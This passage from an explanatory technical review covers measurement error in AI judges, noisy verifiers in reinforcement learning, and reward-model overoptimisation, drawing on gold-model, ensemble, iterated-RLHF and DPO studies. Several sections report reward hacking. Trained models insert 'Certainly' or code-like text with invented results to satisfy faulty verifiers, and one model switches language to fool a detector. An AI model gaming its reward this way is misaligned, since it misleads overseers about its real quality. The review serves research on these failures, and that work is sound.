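### How noise weakens a relationship

Let a be a change's true effect on the pass rate and b its true effect on the resolution rate, both in percentage points. In Schultzberg's illustration, a has a variance of 4 across changes, b has a variance of 0.09, and the squared correlation between them, R²_trial, is 0.6. The team sees only â = a + u, where the error u averages zero and is unrelated to a and b. The error does not alter the covariance with b, but it increases the variance of the measured effect. The slope of a regression of b on â is therefore

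Cov(â, b)/Var(â) = λ·Cov(a, b)/Var(a), where λ = Var(a)/(Var(a) + Var(u)).

The factor λ is the reliability ratio, the share of a noisy measurement's variance that comes from the quantity of interest. Multiplying the true slope by λ gives the smaller slope that the regression would show, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The judge's measured effects have a standard error of 1 point, so λ = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An extra point on the pass rate is actually associated with 0.116 more points of resolution, but the regression would show 0.093. A longer log would not correct this error, because more data would only make the estimate of 0.093 more precise.

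Error in the A/B tests does not bias the slope, but it scatters the points and lowers the correlation. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the measured resolution effects have a reliability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The squared correlation shrinks by both reliabilities:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might give up on the judge, although the small A/B tests lower the figure more than the judge does. If the team knows how large the errors are, it can correct for them by squaring the standard errors to get the noise variances and subtracting those from the observed variances.

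| | Observed | Noise | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on the pass rate | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of effects on the resolution rate | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Squared correlation | 0.24 | | 0.60 |

The correction works on average but is imprecise for a single log. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R²_trial of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. On average, the uncorrected estimates were 0.37 too low and the corrected ones were 0.03 too high, but a corrected estimate from a single log was typically off by about 0.17.

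The zero in the covariance row is a risky assumption. If the team scores the same customer sessions that it uses to measure resolution, a lucky sample raises both numbers. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.6. Understating the standard errors by 20% is safer because it leaves some attenuation in place, giving an estimate of 0.34.

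### Classical error and Berkson error

The errors so far are classical, meaning that the score equals the truth plus noise unrelated to the truth. With Berkson error, the truth equals the score plus noise unrelated to the score. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains how this arises in radiation studies, where researchers often assign everyone in a group the group's average dose and the individual doses vary around it. Berkson error does not attenuate the slope of a linear relationship. If y = c·x and x = w + noise, where x is the truth and w is the score, then y = c·w + c·noise, and the slope on w is still c.

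A reward model that predicts average human judgement resembles the group average, because it gives replies with the same features the same score, and their true rewards vary around that score. If its predictions were perfect averages, its error would be pure Berkson error. The error of a judge whose verdict on the same reply varies at random is closer to classical error.

The type of error affects how much of a measured improvement is real. Under weak optimisation, training raises the learned reward by about Var(r̂)/β and the true reward by about Cov(r*, r̂)/β, where the variance and covariance are taken over the reference policy's responses. These two gains are equal under Berkson error, but under classical error the true gain is λ times the measured one. The same shrinkage applies to a response picked for its high score.

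Real reward models have both Berkson error, because they miss details that raters care about, and classical error, because they estimate the averages from limited data. The Berkson property holds only for replies like those that people labelled. Suppose long replies in the labelled data were better on average because they contained more detail. A policy that learns to pad its replies will get the same score as those long replies without the detail, so the noise around the score no longer averages zero and the error becomes differential.

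### Other corrections

Regression calibration is one of several ways to correct for classical error besides subtracting variances. *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* describes it as predicting the true value from the noisy one, then using the prediction in the main analysis. In the support example, a measured gain of 3 points becomes a predicted true gain of 0.5 + 0.8 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.5, where 0.5 is the average effect of past changes on the pass rate. Regressing resolution on these predictions gives the correct slope of 0.116. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, a review of nutrition research, reports that the method usually needs repeated measurements on a subsample if the error is random, and a separate reference instrument if it is systematic. The method also requires a linear relation between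 the two instruments with constant scatter.

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, deliberately adds more noise and tracks how much worse the estimate gets. If the team adds noise with a variance of 1 to the judge's measured effects, the slope falls from 0.093 to 0.077, and with a variance of 2 it falls to 0.066. Fitting a curve to these slopes and extending it back to zero measurement error gives 0.116, provided the curve has the right shape. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that both methods can use an assumed error variance when no validation data exist. A team can then try several plausible values.

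The team can estimate the true slope without knowing the error variance by using an instrumental variable. This is a second measurement that is related to the true effect but has independent errors, such as the judge's pass rate on a fresh set of tickets. Dividing the second measurement's covariance with resolution by its covariance with the first measurement gives the true slope, because only the true effect contributes to either covariance. But two runs of the same judge share its systematic mistakes, so using them this way can remove only sampling error.

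Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested a simple correction on synthetic data about 100,000 users of a language model. The true effect of model quality on engagement was 1.0, and the uncorrected estimate was 0.876. The correlation between users' task habits in different periods suggested a reliability of 0.861, and dividing the uncorrected estimate by this figure gave 1.017. Tribbia notes that the correction is only approximate in a non-linear model like his. With real users, genuine changes in habits would also lower the correlation and make the correction too large.

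All these methods become harder to use when someone has acted on the noisy measurement. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) studies algorithms that choose a treatment for each person from an imperfect reading, for example of stress. Subtracting the known error variance works when there is only one treatment. When the algorithm chooses between two, people whose readings were too high by chance are more likely to get one of them, so the errors within each group no longer have the assumed variance. Guo and colleagues fixed this by weighting each observation according to the probability of the chosen treatment, which requires every treatment to have some chance of being chosen. Schultzberg describes the same problem in logs that contain only changes that scored well in an earlier check. In one such log, subtracting the noise gives an R²_trial of 1 when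 the true value is 0.6.

### A judge that answers yes or no

Noise that averages zero leaves the difference between two averages unbiased. A judge that answers yes or no makes a different kind of error, because it can only underrate a good reply and only overrate a bad one. Let its sensitivity (Se) be the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity (Sp) the share of bad replies that it fails. If a share p of all replies are good, the pass rate is

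Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + J·p, where J = Se + Sp − 1.

The constant cancels when one compares two versions of the agent, so the measured difference is J times the true one. J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In Schultzberg's example, Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.95, so J is 0.85 and a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that estimated effects also shrink towards zero when language models predict how users will respond. If J is the same for every change, it does not lower R²_trial, and dividing the measured differences by J restores the original scale.

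Equal accuracy on both versions is a strong assumption. Suppose the judge passes 87% of the new version's good replies but 90% of the old version's, perhaps because the new version has an unfamiliar style.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Pass rate, equal accuracy | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Pass rate, new version judged with lower sensitivity | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

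A three-point difference in sensitivity has made the better agent look worse. With 1,000 replies from each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the team would know that the result was uncertain. With a million replies from each, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.39 to −0.11 points, and the team would confidently reject the better agent.

Schultzberg mentions one documented cause of such differences, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing. Swapping the agent's model might therefore change the judge's accuracy while a small prompt edit does not, which would also distort the relationship in the log of past changes. Subtracting sampling variance does not correct this. The team needs human labels on replies from both versions to measure Se and Sp separately for each. If it knows only that neither Se nor Sp differs between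 versions by more than three points, the measured −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. Measuring the difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would take about 2,000 good replies from each version.

### Noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning

The same algebra applies when a yes-or-no checker supplies the reward for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as a set of unit tests gives each response a 1 or a 0. A basic policy-gradient update moves the policy in the direction of the average of r·∇log π, where ∇log π is the direction that makes the response more likely. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a response with true reward r* gets an average reward of (1 − Sp) + J·r*. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so the constant vanishes again:

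E[r̂·∇log π] = J·E[r*·∇log π].

Random mistakes make the expected step shorter without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this to GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. Let p now be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In their simplified model,

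dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²·(1 − p)².

Wrong answers die out if J > 0 and take over if J < 0. In experiments training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, accuracy also switched from rising to falling as J fell below zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

Later experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and, with some probability, reversed all the test results for a prompt. The average score on correct tests was 0.890 without noise. At the noise rates they tried up to 20%, it stayed within one point of that, and at 30%, where J is 0.4, it fell by two points. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20% noise. Performance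 dropped substantially at 40%.

The pattern of mistakes mattered even at a fixed error rate. At 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed all results for a prompt together, but 0.854 when they reversed each test result independently. The expected reward is the same in both cases, but standardising within a group is non-linear, so the two kinds of noise affect the result differently. Only two runs used independent noise, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

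Other researchers dispute that noise only slows learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that when small models trained on school mathematics with a noisy verifier, extra compute did not close the gap with noise-free training. That study varied the number of responses per prompt, whereas Rad and colleagues' result concerns the limit of long training. Rad and colleagues' equations suggest that training may need many steps to approach that limit. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traced one earlier finding of robustness to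 noise mainly to correct answers left in the supposedly noisy data. They also object that real verifiers usually follow fixed rules, so their mistakes are not random.

Algorithms can correct for random errors when the error rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an unbiased reward from the two error rates. For a yes-or-no verifier, subtracting 1 − Sp from the noisy reward and dividing by J recovers r* on average but also magnifies the noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and then removes the bias from the gradient. Dividing the whole gradient by a constant has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so it cannot correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

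Mistakes that follow a pattern can turn the gradient, because the policy learns to produce them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which raised accuracy from about 20% to 90% with a correct verifier. They then planted specific faults in the verifier:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
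| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Models trained with the "Certainly" fault mostly kept their correct arithmetic and added the word at the start. Models trained with the "python" fault wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, so the reward reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. When the verifier accepted close answers, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so J had fallen to about zero, although the verifier's rules had not changed. J depends on the policy as well as the verifier, so a value measured before training may not hold later.

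Egashira and colleagues also found that training can go worse with a verifier that makes fewer mistakes at the start. They lowered the initial error rate by halving the range of accepted answers, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct one. Training probably suffered because this pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. By contrast, a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and so nearly every correct answer at first, only delayed learning. One model got past it by switching to Chinese, and the other by adding repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

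### Deciding whether to ship, test or kill a change

Schultzberg's support team wants to use the judge to decide which changes still need an A/B test. Under his rule, the team ships a change without a test if the probability that it fails to improve resolution is at most α. The team drops the change if the probability that it improves resolution is at most α, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

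To calculate these probabilities, the team first removes the noise from its log and then puts back the noise in the new measurement. In the example, changes improve resolution by 0.05 points on average. For a new change with a measured gain of x points, the predicted effect on resolution is

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093·(x − 0.5).

The prediction m(x) uses the attenuated slope because x is noisy. Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465²/5) = 0.216. With α = 10%, the team can ship a change if m(x) is at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277, which requires a measured gain of 2.94 points. It kills changes below −3.02. Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes, kills 6%, and still needs to test the other 80%. If it had left the A/B noise in the scatter, it would have required a gain of 5.1 points and shipped only about 2%.

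The calculation assumes that past changes and the next one come from the same population and that the measurement errors average zero, have known sizes and are unrelated to each other. It also assumes normal distributions and a positive relationship between the two effects. Schultzberg regards the common population as the strongest assumption. In his constructed example, the judge has no predictive value within either of two types of change, but one type has higher average effects on both measures. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.81, so a team must define the types before it looks at the data.

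A hidden mixture is more dangerous because the team cannot separate the types. In one simulation, a fifth of changes had a weak, offset relationship between score and outcome. The corrected R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to improve resolution, compared with a target of 10%. Estimation error can also push the failure rate above its target. When the target was 5%, a fifth of simulated logs of 100 changes produced rules that exceeded it, as did 6% of logs of 400 changes.

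### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments on its headlines. Each experiment showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers and counted clicks. After excluding experiments that had too few views or came from a period when randomisation had failed, he had 183 comparisons between two headlines. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline from 0 to 100 five times.

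Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship, so none shipped and all 183 comparisons went to an A/B test. Separate estimates for ten types of headline change reached at most 0.15, but each type had only 9 to 27 comparisons and none showed a clear relationship.

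The judge had rated how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, but the outcome was clicks, which a headline may attract by withholding that information. The weak relationship between the two is therefore little evidence about a judge that tries to predict clicks. It does show that precise measurements can have almost no predictive value, and that the rule then falls back on testing. The rule shipped no changes, so the data could not test whether the changes it ships would stay within the promised error rate.

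### Drift that the rule hides

Once the team uses the rule, it measures resolution only for changes with middling scores, and ships or kills the rest without outcome data. If large gains in the judge's score stop helping customers, the results of the remaining A/B tests may barely change.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, each point of true gain on the judge's measure beyond the first 2 points lowered the expected effect on resolution instead of raising it. This could happen if developers had started to exploit the judge. The team kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were harmful. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

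The remedy is to also A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would ship, so that the audited changes represent all the shipped ones. With an audit rate of 40%, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. Harmful changes fell from 59 to 23 per run. The audits don't have to delay a launch, since the team can ship the change and keep a small share of customers on the old version for comparison.

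Audits accumulate slowly if few changes qualify for shipping. Spotify ships a positive result from only about 12% of its A/B tests, according to its *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, and recommends using AI judges before experiments, not in place of them. Schultzberg notes that a rule that ships few changes also avoids few tests, so a team using it loses little by auditing most of those changes.

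Policy training is like shipping every update based on the judge's score, so the developer has no outcome data unless they collect it. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar to audits by replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to rescue runs that would have stalled, but runs heading for collapse needed it on every second step.

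## Training against a simulated human: the gold reward model experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against these smaller models. By scoring the policies' responses with the gold model, they could track true reward throughout training without paying for human labels. Most later experiments on overoptimisation use some version of this design.

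### The rise and fall of true reward

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each reward model, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning with PPO.

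Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the learned score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in gold score over the reference policy was close to

d·(α − γ·d) for best-of-N, and

d·(α − γ·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α makes the curve climb more steeply, and a larger γ makes it decline earlier. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

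Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted the data less well and extrapolated worse.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came almost entirely from a smaller γ. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, while going through the same 2,000 four times didn't help.

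A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

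KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because PPO moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-N did for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked similar, although PPO reached a higher peak.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the one a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

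### What random noise can explain

Part of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the true rewards of the candidate responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned reward adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Among 100 responses, the one with the highest learned reward then scores about 3.5 on that measure but has a true reward of about 1.8, because half of its score comes from favorable noise.

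Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name that James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will disappoint on average, because a high estimate is partly the result of a lucky error. With normal rewards and noise, the remedy is again to shrink by the reliability ratio λ:

E[r* | r̂ = s] = μ + λ·(s − μ),

where μ is the average reward and the noise averages zero. Here λ is one half. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for other noise distributions if the noise is small and bounded.

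Since λ is positive, a higher learned score always means a higher expected true reward. Noise of this kind reduces the gains from selection but never reverses them, so it cannot fully explain why the curves fall.

A small change to the noise is enough to produce a decline. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the other 1%, chosen at random. The error still averages zero at every level of true reward.

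| Candidates (N) | Equal noise on all responses: learned | Equal noise on all responses: true | Large noise on 1%: learned | Large noise on 1%: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

The second reward model is better when there are only a few candidates, because it usually scores all of them without error. With thousands of candidates, the highest-scoring one almost always comes from the noisy 1%, where only a tenth of a high score reflects true reward. The true reward would eventually rise slowly again at much larger N, but error with a heavy enough tail can eliminate the gain entirely.

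Errors that depend on the kind of response can also cause a decline. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length can push the policy to write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments, γ, mostly to such errors on responses unlike those in the training data, and the shortfall in α mostly to noise.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

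Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simplified model. The model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons, and chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

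σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts. For the limit from K, let Δ be the gain. A standard inequality limits how much a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity, and for every t > 0 it gives

t·Δ ≤ K + log E_π0[exp(t·(r* − μ))] ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

The last step holds because the reference policy selects responses independently of their rewards, so those rewards are normally distributed. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ·√(2K).

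M limits the possible gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about the rest, so choosing a response that was not compared yields μ on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

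Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this ceiling, for example by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, and using the resulting ranking. For large K and M, the gain is then about σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so this gain and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random errors in the labels don't change the result for large M, because each response takes part in many comparisons.

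The formula implies that returns to data diminish steeply. If p is 1%, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K would waste information, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice is easier to apply to changes in the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about log 10 = 2.3, or by half that if one goes by the gain the construction achieves.

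They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then ran best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. For each M, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of N, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M.

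| Function of M (0.6-billion model, no label noise) | R² of the fit |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The fits were also good for the larger reward models (R² of 0.989 and 0.972). Reweighting responses by the exponential formula gave almost the same results as best-of-N. When the researchers sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

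The experiments establish that the gains are roughly logarithmic, but the square root is less certain. Over this range, √log M and log M have almost the same shape, and the data for the smallest reward model do not distinguish them. With label noise, log M fitted slightly better. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models when the labels had no noise. Each fit used only ten values of M, and the researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. The fits also don't directly test the advice on K.

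The theory assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed. But real responses to a prompt resemble one another, and the gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The researchers also used no human labels and trained no policy.

The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. In the proof, the learned reward is the average true reward given all the labels, so its error is pure Berkson error and optimising it never lowers true reward. The formula therefore describes where true reward levels off for an ideal reward model, but with a real one, true reward can fall instead.

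### Combining several reward models

If part of the error is due to chance, using several reward models should be safer than using one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because a response does well only if the reward models consistently give it high scores. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people.

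In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The two pessimistic methods showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01. With a single reward model, this took a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

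Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about responses from an optimised policy, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs therefore worked better. In best-of-N summarisation, the summaries they selected beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

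Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human-labelled data. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality. When it was trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

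A simple decomposition shows the limit. Let the error of reward model i be s + u_i, where s is an error that all the models share and u_i is its own. Averaging k models gives an error with variance

Var(s) + Var(u)/k.

If both variances are 1, the total is 2 for one model and 1.2 for five, and it can't fall below 1 however many models are added. Under weak optimisation the loss is proportional to this variance, so five models remove 40% of the loss, and adding more can't remove more than half. Pessimism doesn't help with s either, because s doesn't affect how much the models disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for trained policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the ideal one, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best under the biased average.

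The two sets of experiments may differ because Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which gave the reward models no consistent mistake to learn. Human preferences, by contrast, contain consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model can learn and exaggerate.

Pessimistic scoring also requires the models' scores to be comparable, but Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. If one model's constant happens to be low, its score will always be the lowest and the other four models will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the scores of each pair centred near zero.

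### Updating the reward model during training

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of training. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each starts with a fresh reward model of the same quality, retraining raises the gold score by γ·d·log k. The benefit grows slowly, since log k is 0.7 for two rounds, 1.1 for three and 1.4 for four.

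*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The best method was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the reference each time. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive.

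Some of this improvement came from the pooled dataset growing with every round. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first reward model. So the fresh responses themselves must have helped, presumably because they resembled what the policy later produced.

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because they had already learned bad habits from the first reward model and lost much of the variety in their responses. Mixing the old and new policy weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. These results do not contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes short rounds that end before such damage occurs, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round with almost no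 KL penalty. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained under every method.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to update the reward model without new labels. Their system, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while writing a response. After every training step, R2M updates a small part of the reward model. It treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and an extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

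R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The average response became slightly shorter, so longer responses do not explain the gain. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise gave a win rate of 26.4%, and updating the scoring layer without them gave 31.8%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

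These results are good evidence that R2M trains better policies in this setting, but weaker evidence that it prevents overoptimisation, because Huang and colleagues report benchmark win rates, not how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. The reward model also learns from its own rankings, so it could reinforce its mistakes. If it overrates flattery, the top response in each group will tend to be flattering, and the update will widen the gap between that response's score and the others'.

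### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not avoid the problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 simulated the human by comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

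The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. With small values of β, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by pointing out that the training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, whether each has probability 0.5 or each has probability 0.001 and the third response, which nobody has judged, has 0.998. In a small simulated task, all three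 methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

More data would reduce this freedom, but DPO can fail even with unlimited, accurate data. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when the policy can't. DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can represent, and gives most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data.

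Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first wins 73% of these, as it should given the true rewards, and DPO fits this rate by setting θ = 1/β. But raising θ also makes the second response, which has the highest reward, less likely.

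With β = 10, DPO gives θ = 0.1 and the average true reward falls to 1.97. Maximising the true reward with the same KL penalty would give θ of about −0.05 and an average of 2.02. DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction even though every label was statistically correct. Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables in the loss, and report that it matches held-out human preferences better than the original.

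### How well a gold model represents people

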